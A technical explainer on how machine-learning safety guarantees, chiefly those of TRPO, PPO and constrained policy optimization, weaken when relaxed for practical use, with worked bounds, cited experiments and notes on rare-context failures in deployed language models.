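# What survives of a safety guarantee after it is relaxed for practical use

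## What a safety guarantee says and how it gets relaxed

A safety guarantee in machine learning is a theorem that limits how badly a system can do. It might cap the share of patients to whom a dosing program gives a harmful dose, or how much one round of training can reduce performance. The method in the theorem is often impossible to run, or uselessly slow. It may require checking every situation the system could meet, or taking steps so small that training would never finish. So the people who build the system check the average situation instead, or take larger steps that worked well in trials. The method as the theorem describes it is the proved version, and the method as people run it is the relaxed version. A paper may contain the proved version in its theorem and the relaxed version in its experiments, so a reader can easily assume the guarantee covers both.

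Structural engineering codes similarly replaced a full probabilistic analysis of each structure with a few multipliers on loads and strengths, but the code writers calibrated those multipliers to a stated probability of failure.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives a harmful answer. Testers draw n prompts at random from those that users send, score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and take the average, p̂. The true rate is μ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives in full, limits the chance of a large gap between the two:

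P(|p̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The bounded quantity is the gap between the measured rate and the true one. The range of situations is the whole stream of user prompts, taken on average, so the inequality gives no information about any single prompt. The constants are the two 2s, which come from the proof rather than from tuning. The assumptions are that the draws are independent, that they all come from the same stream, and that every score lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side, usually written δ, is the chance that the bound fails, and the confidence level is one minus δ. Any two of n, ε and δ determine the third. At 95% confidence, estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes 738 prompts, and estimating it to within one point takes 18,445.

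The proof relies on independent draws to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. Seldin points out that without independence, the average may never approach the true rate. A tester can easily lose independence, for example by sending one prompt 738 times to a chatbot that always answers it the same way, which gives no more information than sending it once. The 95% confidence level is also easy to misread. It means that if the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the measured rate would be within five percentage points of the true rate, μ, in at least 95% of the repetitions. It is not a probability about μ, which is a fixed number.

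*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, uses a different division, suited to systems that act in the world. A safety specification defines the property the system must keep, a world model describes the effects of the system's actions, and a verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification within that model. Ideally, the verifier produces a proof that covers all inputs. Otherwise, it may give a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or at least an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and the proposal includes a simple formula for the effect of errors in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.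 With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to about 61% over 500 steps.

The same proposal ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, strong guarantees start at level 8, and a sound bound on the failure probability is at level 9. However good the original theorem was, a relaxed version with no theorem of its own belongs near the bottom, with other systems that have only been tested.

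### Bounds that are true and useless

Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is correct but rules out no possible result. The plainest case is an upper limit above 100% on an error rate, and Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) report several in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. They had a Gemini model detect hate speech with the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" and computed a limit on its error rate at 90% confidence. The limit was 197.7%, while the error measured on test data was 14.5%. They then searched for a prompt that would make the bound small, and gave the calculation a hint about what the prompt was for. The limit fell to 46.8%, still about four times the measured error of 11.2%. Part of that drop came from sample size, since the first limit is 81.8% when recomputed for the same 160 examples.

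*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a classical error bound to plausible figures for a long piece of model-written text. The resulting limit on the error in the reward is 1,677, though the reward itself never exceeds 1.

For a long time, bounds for neural networks were usually vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) lists the exceptions, starting with a 2017 bound by Dziugaite and Roy for a three-layer network with randomised weights. A later bound for the language model LLaMA 2 covers a copy compressed to two bits per weight, not the original model. This is the reverse of relaxing a guarantee, because the theorem stays intact and the model is changed to fit it. The result is the same kind of mismatch, since the proof covers a different model from the one users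 rely on.

A bound's looseness depends on the proof as well as the system. If a system gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate of harmful answers below 3.9% at 95% confidence. A sharper inequality in Seldin's book, applied to the same data under the same assumptions, puts it below 0.3%. Such looseness is a common reason for relaxing a method. A setting computed from a loose bound makes the system far more restrictive than necessary, and a developer who notices will want to loosen the setting by hand.

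### The usual replacements

Five replacements keep coming back:

- A maximum over all states becomes an average over the states the system happened to visit, since nobody can check every state.
- A constant derived in the proof becomes a tuned hyperparameter, which is a setting that someone chose because it worked well in trials.
- An exact quantity, such as the true value of an action, becomes an estimate from samples, and the error of the estimate drops out of the analysis.
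- A proved confidence bound becomes a standard statistical test, which needs less data but may hold only approximately.
- An assumption that someone should verify becomes one that everybody takes for granted.

Some relaxations weaken a safety guarantee more than others. Estimation error can be included in the guarantee's bound if the error itself can be bounded, and a relaxation that uses an average sometimes has a weaker theorem of its own. The guarantee is harder to restore when a hyperparameter was chosen because it worked on ten tasks, since the proof doesn't account for success in trials.

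### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Many guarantees concern agents that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and collecting rewards. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard vocabulary. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at a given moment. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps ahead counts for 13% as much as an immediate one. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the expected return if the policy chooses as usual in the same state. If the expected return at a junction is 10 under the policy, and 12 after turning left,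 then turning left has an advantage of 2.

A language model fits the same scheme. Its state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, which Li and colleagues call the context, and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Training changes the policy, and a proof about training needs a measure of how much. The total variation distance (TV) compares the old and new probabilities in one state by taking half the sum of the absolute differences:

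TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

It runs from 0 to 1. A TV of 0.02 means that no action, and no set of actions, became more than two percentage points likelier or less likely. The other common measure, the KL divergence, is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are equal, has no upper limit, and generally changes if P and Q are swapped. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain request 99% of the time before an update and 35% of the time after it. If we count only whether it refuses or complies, the TV is 0.64 and the KL divergence from old to new is about 1 nat.

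KL is convenient because the expected divergences at successive tokens add up to the divergence of the whole text. TV is convenient because it directly limits how much any average can change. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

For a KL of 1 nat, the ceiling is 0.71, not far above the 0.64 in the refusal example. Pinsker's inequality itself becomes vacuous above 2 nats, where the ceiling exceeds 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares it with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which gives a lower ceiling once KL passes 1.594 nats.

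### Why an average cannot stand in for a maximum

Some proofs need the KL divergence to be small in every state, but the program people run limits only its average. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average, however strict, implies any limit on the maximum. In their counterexample, one context occurs with probability p, and the KL between the old and new policies there is 1. The policies are identical in every other context, so the average KL is p, which can be as small as one likes while the maximum stays at 1.

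Suppose the rare context in the counterexample occurs with probability p = 0.001. An average KL of 0.001 is a small update if the change is spread evenly across contexts, because Pinsker's inequality then prevents any action's probability from moving by more than 2.2 percentage points in any context. In the counterexample, nothing changes 99.9% of the time, but refusals in the rare context may drop from 99% to 35%. Both updates have the same average KL, so a program that limits only the average will accept both or reject both.

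The average does limit how common large changes are. By Markov's inequality, which is in Seldin's book, if the average KL is 0.001, the KL can be 1 or more in at most 0.1% of contexts, weighted by how often they occur. The counterexample reaches this limit exactly. In practice, a program estimates the average from a batch of samples. A batch of 1,000 independently drawn contexts has a 37% chance of missing the counterexample's rare context, in which case the measured change is zero.

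This matters because harm in rare contexts is often the reason for wanting a guarantee. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, and that the risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to draw out the bad behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each will produce about one harmful output a day. They also put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They got harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, as tests usually do, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

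Sharp changes in rare contexts do happen in deployed products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update meant to help the chatbot recognise distress. Heise's news report *ChatGPT* gives the company's figures: about 0.01% of messages show signs of a condition such as psychosis or mania, and the share of these conversations that got the desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92%. If we count only whether a response was of the desired kind, this change has a KL of about 1.3 nats. Because it affects only 0.01% of messages, it adds roughly 0.0001 nats to the average. The reverse change, from 92% to 27%, would add slightly less, so a limit on average KL that allowed this improvement would also allow the behaviour to get worse by the same amount.

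### Four questions for each method

A relaxed version may keep a weaker theorem, or it may keep none and still fail very rarely. The name of the method and the theorem in its paper do not settle which. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What did the researchers prove, about which quantity, over which situations and under which assumptions?
2. What did they replace to make the method run?
3. Does any theorem still cover the relaxed version, and how tight is its bound?
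4. What failure rate did anyone measure afterwards?

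## Trust region policy optimization: a proof of steady improvement becomes a step size

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) trains an agent in rounds. In each round the agent acts under its current policy, and the program estimates which actions turned out better than usual and shifts the policy towards them. The estimates describe the old policy, so they become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it, and too large a step can leave the agent worse than before. The trust region is the set of new policies close enough to the old one for the estimates to hold. TRPO's theorem gives a way to choose steps that can never lower the expected return, but the steps people take in practice are hundreds or thousands of times larger, measured in KL divergence.

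### The cautious mixture of 2002

The theorem grew out of *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002). Kakade and Langford started from a weakness in the obvious method, which is to estimate the value of every action and switch to the apparent best one in every state. If the estimates are wrong by up to some amount, the switch can lower performance by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times that amount. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198. Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 when rewards do. With an error of 0.01 in the estimates, the loss can then be as large as 1.98 under this bound, which is nearly twice the full range of returns, so the bound guarantees nothing.

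Their remedy was a new policy that follows the proposed policy with a small probability α and the old policy the rest of the time. Let A be the average advantage of the proposed policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits, and R the largest possible reward. Kakade and Langford proved that if A is positive, setting α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) raises performance by at least A²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the agent follows the proposed policy in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

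Some of that caution is unavoidable. They report that the bound behind this result is exact for every α in a two-state example, so no general theorem about such mixtures can improve on it without further assumptions.

### The theorem

Mixing policies is awkward with neural networks because a program that does it every round has to keep the earlier networks. Schulman and colleagues therefore extended the result to any new policy, not only mixtures.

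Their starting point is an exact identity. The return of a new policy equals the return of the old one plus the old policy's advantages, discounted and added up along the path that the new policy takes. Nobody can evaluate this without running the new policy. So they use a surrogate, which weighs the new policy's actions by the states that the old policy visits:

L(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A(s, a)

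Here η is the expected return, ρ(s) is how often the old policy visits state s (with later visits discounted), π_new(a|s) is the new policy's probability of action a in that state, and A(s, a) is the action's advantage under the old policy. Suppose a driving agent learns that turning left at a junction has a positive advantage. The surrogate increases if the new policy turns left more often, but it doesn't account for the extra time the car will then spend on the roads to the left, where the new policy may drive badly.

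The proof limits the damage from that omission. If the two policies differ by a total variation distance of at most α in every state, one can pair up their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first time they disagree. It goes wrong only over later disagreements, and the chance of two or more within a given stretch shrinks with α². Converting TV to KL gives the bound:

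η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old‖new), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The maximum runs over all states, and ε is now the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.

The right-hand side of this bound, M, equals the old return when the new policy is the same as the old one, because the KL is then zero and the surrogate equals the old return. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest M, so that policy's M cannot be lower than the old return. By the theorem, the policy's true return is at least M, so the return never falls from one round to the next.

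The proved version of the algorithm requires the exact advantage of every action in every state, the KL divergence in every state, and an exact solution to the maximisation.

### What Schulman and colleagues replaced

Schulman and colleagues were open about the differences between this algorithm and the one they ran, and they list three of them.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" drops the penalty C because it leads to "prohibitively small steps". A smaller penalty would have allowed larger steps, but it was hard to choose one that worked reliably. The paper instead sets a hard limit δ on the KL divergence, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest surrogate objective within that limit.

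"Trust Region Policy Optimization" replaces the maximum KL divergence between the old and new policies over all states with an average over the states the old policy visits, because a separate constraint for every state makes the problem impractical to solve. The paper calls this average a "heuristic approximation". Its theorem does not cover an average, though a later theorem, which underlies constrained policy optimization, does.

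TRPO replaces the exact advantages with estimates from samples, and its theory ignores the estimation error. Kakade and Langford had included this error in their analysis. The TRPO paper omits it for simplicity and notes that the same arguments would apply.

The program also solves the problem only approximately. It uses a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the KL, computes the largest step that these allow, and then shrinks the step until the actual surrogate improves and the measured average KL is below δ. Without this check, some steps caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance". But the check relies on estimates from one batch of data, so it cannot establish that the true return has risen.

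Replacing the penalty with a limit would break the proof even without the other two replacements. In the proved version, a policy with a large KL needs a larger surrogate to offset its penalty. Under a fixed limit, any KL below δ carries no penalty. Whether the guarantee still holds then depends on the size of δ, which Schulman and colleagues set to 0.01 for all their experiments.

### The size of the gap

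The theorem can promise a gain only if the surrogate rises by more than the penalty. Let D be the maximum KL. Pinsker's inequality then limits the TV in every state to √(D/2), and a lemma in the TRPO proof limits the average advantage of the new policy in any state to 2ε times the TV. Adding this up over all future steps, with discounting, divides it by 1 − γ:

surrogate gain ≤ ε√(2D)/(1 − γ)

The penalty is 4εγD/(1 − γ)². It grows in proportion to D, while the largest possible gain grows only with the square root of D, so the penalty overtakes the gain as D increases. The ε cancels, and the bound can be positive only if

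D < (1 − γ)²/(8γ²)

The paper's appendix gives γ = 0.99 for the three simulated robots and the Atari games. At that value the ceiling is about 0.0000128, and δ = 0.01 is 784 times larger. δ limits only the average KL, so the KL in a particular state may be even larger.

Every step of the proved version stays within the ceiling, because the algorithm never picks a policy whose penalty exceeds its surrogate gain. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of actions in any state can then rise by at most about a quarter of a percentage point per round, so raising the probability of some behaviour from 10% to 90% would take at least 317 rounds. Schulman and colleagues trained their swimming robot for 200 rounds, so the proved version could not have made a change that large in their experiment.

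At the step size the paper used, δ = 0.01, the bound is vacuous even if the KL limit holds in every state. With a maximum KL of 0.01, the penalty is 396ε and the surrogate gain is at most about 14ε, so the theorem cannot rule out a fall in return of 382ε. The exact identity already shows that no change of policy can lower the return by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε.

Part of the gap comes from simplifications in the proof. Schulman and colleagues convert TV to KL with an inequality that is weaker than Pinsker's by a factor of two, and the last line of their proof rounds the penalty up to simplify the formula. Undoing both raises the ceiling to about 0.0002, so δ is 49 times the ceiling instead of 784 times. The limit on the loss also becomes meaningful, at no more than about 25ε for a maximum KL of 0.01. That limit still doesn't guarantee improvement, and it still depends on the maximum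 KL.

The discount factor matters more than either simplification. With the paper's own constant, a δ of 0.01 is about 6 times the ceiling at γ = 0.9 and about 80,000 times the ceiling at γ = 0.999. When an agent plans further ahead, an early change has more time to lead it into unfamiliar states, and the theorem must cover the worst of them. Raising γ without changing δ, the setting meant to protect the guarantee, therefore moves the developer further from it.

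### The one test of the average against the maximum

Schulman and colleagues tested one of their replacements, the average KL in place of the maximum, by running a variant of TRPO that limits the maximum. The computation was feasible only on cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Over five runs, the variant learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO, which they attributed to the stricter constraint. They concluded that limiting the average had a similar effect to limiting the maximum.

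That is weak evidence for the swap. The cart-pole policy was linear and had only six parameters, compared with 4,806 for the hopping robot and 33,500 for the Atari games. Such a small policy has little room to change sharply in one rare state while staying the same elsewhere, and that is the kind of change that would make the maximum much larger than the average. The test also compared learning curves averaged over five runs, where a bad update in one run can go unnoticed.

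The maximum-KL variant also differed from the proved version, because it limited the KL instead of using the theorem's penalty C. The paper gives the limit as 0.01 in all experiments. The appendix doesn't list γ for cart-pole, but unless γ was below about 0.78, that limit was above the ceiling there too. So the experiment compared two relaxed versions, neither of which had a guarantee.

On harder simulated tasks, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, while the natural gradient, an older method with a fixed penalty coefficient, did not learn to hop or walk forward. In the abstract, Schulman and colleagues write that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" despite its departures from the theory. They observed this on a handful of simulated tasks and did not report how often an update lowered the return.

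### Clipping: a looser limit again

TRPO's step is complicated to compute, and it doesn't work with some common network designs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a method that needs only ordinary gradient steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has no explicit limit on the KL. It looks at the ratio r between the new and old probabilities of each action the agent took, and maximises the average of

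min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A)

where A is now the estimated advantage of that action, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearest end of the range. The usual setting is c = 0.2. If an action had a probability of 50% and a positive advantage, the objective rewards making it likelier up to 60% and gives no further reward beyond that. If its advantage was negative, the reward for making it rarer stops at 40%. When a ratio has moved the wrong way, so that a good action has become rarer, the objective still pulls it back. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes this arrangement as a one-sided trust region.

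The value 0.2 came from trials. Schulman and colleagues ran each candidate setting three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because on one task training made the agent much worse than random. These results are good reason to limit the step somehow, but they have no connection to C or to the theorem's ceiling.

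The 2017 PPO paper supports only the claim that its clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which can overstate the true return. Its introduction, however, calls the objective a lower bound on the policy's performance. In the TRPO theorem, the KL penalty turns the surrogate into a lower bound on the return. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a survey, notes that many PPO implementations omit the KL term and that the intuition of guaranteed improvement is then lost.

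Clipping doesn't keep the ratio within its range either. At the start of a round the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step. If that step is large, it can move ratios far outside the range. Clipping then removes the incentive to move them further, without creating one to bring them back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) showed that a step that improves the objective for some actions can also push another action's ratio further out, because all the probabilities depend on the same network weights. The paper proved that this happens under a certain condition, and found that the condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task.

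Keeping the ratio within the range doesn't limit the KL, as Wang and colleagues also proved. Suppose there are three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the agent took the first. A new policy with probabilities of 50%, 49.9% and 0.1% has a ratio of exactly 1 for that action. The KL grows without limit as the third action's probability approaches zero, even though the ratio stays at 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from language models, where the usual range allows a token's probability to drop from 99% to 80% but not to rise from 0.01% to 1%.

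### What Engstrom and colleagues measured

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined how TRPO and PPO behaved as people used them at the time. They trained agents on three simulated robot tasks (Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid), basing each reported score on at least 80 agents. They also separated the published algorithms from nine smaller features of the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate.

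On Humanoid, they recorded the mean KL and the largest probability ratio every 25 steps. TRPO kept the mean KL within its limit, as expected, since it checks this before accepting a step. The result was nearly the same on data not used for the update. PPO also kept the mean KL low, with or without the extra features, but its largest ratio repeatedly exceeded 1.2, the upper end of the range that clipping was meant to enforce.

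Wang and colleagues found the same thing on more tasks. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on almost all of them, and on three tasks more than 30% of all ratios were outside the range. The largest KL over the sampled states grew during training, and it could reach 40 nats when they widened the range to 0.6.

The limits on the mean KL were also much looser than the one in the original TRPO experiments. Engstrom and colleagues chose TRPO's δ by searching for good performance, which gave 0.04 on Walker2d, 0.07 on Humanoid and 0.13 on Hopper, all at γ = 0.99. These values are about 3,100 to 10,200 times the theorem's ceiling. Tuning δ for reward includes no constraint that keeps it near the value in the proof.

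Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO turned out to come from the extra features:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without extra features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with tuned extra features, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without the extra features, the two algorithms scored about the same on Walker2d and Hopper, and PPO scored 15% higher on Humanoid. Adding the features to TRPO raised its Humanoid score by 76%. A researcher who compared only the published packages would have credited PPO's clipping with gains that came mostly from the extra features.

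Engstrom and colleagues also concluded that PPO does about as well without clipping. This holds on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the version without clipping scored 13% lower, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, however, removing the clipping or widening its range to 0.6 made learning fail on every task.

The learning rates probably explain much of the disagreement. After tuning, Engstrom and colleagues trained the version without clipping at a learning rate 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's, so each gradient step was smaller. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, also found that PPO without clipping keeps the KL small when the learning rate is small. The step has to be limited, but either the clipping range or the learning rate can limit it, and people choose both by trial.

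Garg and colleagues also questioned why clipping helps. During training, a few samples produce extremely large gradients, and this becomes more common as the new policy moves away from the old one. They removed the clipping and combined the samples using a statistical method that resists outliers, and the result nearly matched full PPO. If this explanation is right, clipping works mostly because it limits the effect of outliers, so its success is poor evidence for the theory of trust regions.

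### What estimated advantages cost

The proof also assumes exact advantages, whereas standard implementations estimate them. These implementations compute each update from about 2,000 samples, each consisting of a state and the action taken in it. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the resulting gradients with a reference gradient computed from ten million samples. They matched poorly, especially on Humanoid and later in training, and sometimes were uncorrelated or pointed in partly opposite directions. The network that predicts returns, which is used to compute advantages, was off by about 50%.

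Ilyas and colleagues then checked whether steps that raise the surrogate also raise the true reward, which is the closest of the measurements to a test of the theorem's guarantee. Early in training, they generally did. Later, many steps raised the surrogate but lowered the reward. Using far more samples made the surrogate match the reward much more closely for TRPO, but the mismatch remained for PPO, so better estimates alone would not have fixed it.

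The agents still improved during training. A method can make progress on average even when many individual updates make the agent worse, and this hardly matters for a game or a simulated robot. The theorem's stronger guarantee, that no update would lower the expected return, would matter to someone who deploys the agent after every update.

### Attempts to restore the guarantee

Wang and colleagues tried to modify PPO so that the theorem would apply to it. Their version adds a penalty once the KL in a state passes a threshold. They proved that it never lowers the return if the penalty coefficient equals C and the KL is the maximum over all states. At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, but their experiments used a coefficient of 5 and computed each sample's penalty from the KL in its own state. The version they tested had no guarantee, for the same reasons as TRPO, although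 its average reward was about 15% higher than PPO's on Hopper and 25% higher on Walker2d.

Another approach is to limit the KL state by state. *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Otto, Becker and colleagues, 2021) adds a final layer to the policy network that pulls its output back whenever it moves too far from the old policy in the current state. Results were similar to or better than those of existing methods. During training, though, the layer could enforce the limit only in states the agent had visited. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly replaces the maximum over all states with the maximum over a sample, because the true maximum is intractable in large problems. Such a limit catches a sharp change in any sampled state, which an average can miss, but it gives no protection in rare states outside the sample.

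The guarantee can survive on small problems. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports a method that kept its lower bound on performance throughout a set of classical control tasks while matching or beating the alternatives.

Common practice has moved back towards limiting the average KL. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that modern implementations often use clipping and also stop reusing a batch of data once the measured KL passes a threshold. *Align and Filter* (2026) restates the TRPO bound, describes the average KL as a heuristic for the maximum, and adds that returns can be non-decreasing if the threshold is conservative enough. For the TRPO theorem to guarantee this at γ = 0.99, the threshold would have to be about 0.00001 and apply in every state.

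## Constrained policy optimization: a theorem for the averaged version

TRPO's theorem requires the KL divergence to be small in every state, but the program limits only the average. A later theorem covers the average directly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) builds on it to develop CPO, a method for training agents under a safety limit. This relaxed version has its own theorem, but at the usual step size the theorem's bound is vacuous, and in later benchmarks CPO often exceeded its limits.

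In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent collects costs as well as rewards. A warehouse robot might earn a reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 for every second it spends in an area reserved for people. The designer sets a limit d, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

With a separate limit on unsafe behaviour, the designer doesn't have to guess how heavily to penalize it. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalty weights on a four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a circle and penalized for leaving a safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot left the safe zone very often, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

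The limit applies to the average over episodes. With d = 25, a robot satisfies the constraint whether it incurs a cost of 25 in every episode or a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the others.

### Why an average is enough

The error in TRPO's surrogate arises because the old and new policies visit different states. Achiam and colleagues first show that this error is at most the size of the shift in visits, multiplied by the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. They then show that the shift is at most a multiple of the average TV between the policies, taken over the states that the old policy visits.

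The second step is new. Both policies visit the same states with the same probabilities until the new policy acts differently. The new policy can therefore reach an unfamiliar state only by first departing from the old policy in a familiar one, and the average includes that departure. Anything may happen after that, so the proof assumes the worst for the rest of the discounted future, which adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

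Theorem 1 in the paper is general, and lets any function of the state stand in for the old policy's expected future return. Using the true expected return gives Corollary 1:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − (2γε/(1 − γ)²) · average TV

As before, η is the expected return and L is the surrogate. But ε now has a slightly different meaning: in each state, take the advantage averaged over the new policy's actions, and ε is the largest absolute value of this average in any state. Corollary 2 is the matching upper limit on the expected cost, with a subscript C for cost:

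η_C(new) ≤ L_C(new) + (2γε_C/(1 − γ)²) · average TV

Corollary 3 replaces the average TV in both formulas with √(average KL/2). It follows from Pinsker's inequality and the fact that an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The corollary gives a theoretical justification for using the average KL in TRPO's program, which had been only a heuristic.

Achiam (2016) had already proved the result for returns in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*. That paper also covers another of TRPO's replacements, the use of estimated advantages. If the estimates in a state are wrong by at most some amount, the bound still holds with a penalty that grows with that amount. The result is hard to use, though, because nobody knows the largest error during training.

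The bound also still contains a maximum over states, inside ε. Suppose that in one state out of a thousand, the new policy drives the warehouse robot off a loading dock. The average divergence hardly changes, but ε_C becomes as large as the expected cost of the fall. The bound still holds because it includes ε_C, but someone who watches only the average KL will not notice the increase. Achiam called estimating ε the only challenge in applying the theorem and suggested using either a worst-case value, which may make the steps too small, or a heuristic value, which may let performance fall. CPO's program uses neither value, because it never computes ε.

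### Fourteen times looser than no trust region

The corollaries lead directly to a version of the method with a proven guarantee. It reduces the surrogate return by a penalty proportional to the square root of the average KL, and adds a similar margin to the surrogate cost before comparing it with the limit d. If the first policy is within the limit and the coefficients are large enough, the return never falls and the cost never exceeds d.

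Achiam and colleagues expected this version to take steps that were too small, because the penalties are steep when γ is close to 1. CPO drops the penalty and the margin. It looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return, subject to a surrogate cost of at most d and an average KL of at most δ. Two propositions limit the resulting damage. Proposition 1 applies to TRPO as well:

η(new) ≥ η(old) − √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²

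It holds because keeping the old policy is always an option, so the chosen policy's surrogate gain cannot be negative. Proposition 2 covers the cost:

η_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)²

At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so Proposition 1 allows the return to fall by more than that range unless ε is below about 0.07.

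A smaller ε doesn't help much either. The exact identity that TRPO starts from already limits any fall in return to 100ε without a trust region, and the bound in Proposition 1 is 14 times looser. The same comparison works for the cost, since if the old policy was within its limit, the identity alone keeps the new policy's cost below d + 100ε_C.

Proposition 1 improves on the identity only if δ is below (1 − γ)²/(2γ²), or about 0.00005. The penalised version can guarantee a gain only below the same value. This limit is four times the one from TRPO's original theorem and applies to the average KL instead of the maximum, so the new theorem is an advance. But the usual δ of 0.01 is still 196 times too large.

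The gap was wider in the 2017 experiments, which used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. With these values, the excess in Proposition 2 is about 5,600ε_C. In one task, a simulated point robot collected apples and had to avoid eight bombs, each with a cost of 1, under a limit of 0.1. Even if ε_C were 0.01, the proposition would allow an expected cost of about 56, seven times the cost of hitting all eight bombs.

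Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight in the sense that both sides are zero when the policy doesn't change. The bounds may still be loose after a step of ordinary size.

### A second round of approximation

The propositions assume that the program solves CPO's problem exactly, which takes too much computation for a neural network. The program instead approximates the problem and shrinks its steps as TRPO does, and it also treats the surrogate cost as linear. The cost and KL limits then have to hold only for estimates from one batch of samples.

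Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region can bring it back under. The program then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the estimated cost as fast as the trust region allows. Proposition 2 assumes that the new policy's surrogate cost is at most d, so it doesn't apply to a recovery step.

Achiam and colleagues knew these approximations could cause violations, so they added what they called "a factor of safety". A second network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task, and the program multiplies this probability by a weight and adds it to the cost. They set the weight to 1 in three tasks and 0.01 in a fourth, and left the prediction out of the bomb task described above. Another setting controls how much later observations count in the estimated cost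 advantages. Leaving it at 1 made the more complex robots take unsafe steps, so Achiam and colleagues chose 0.5 after trying three values. Both settings affect how often the agent breaks its limit, and neither appears in the theorem.

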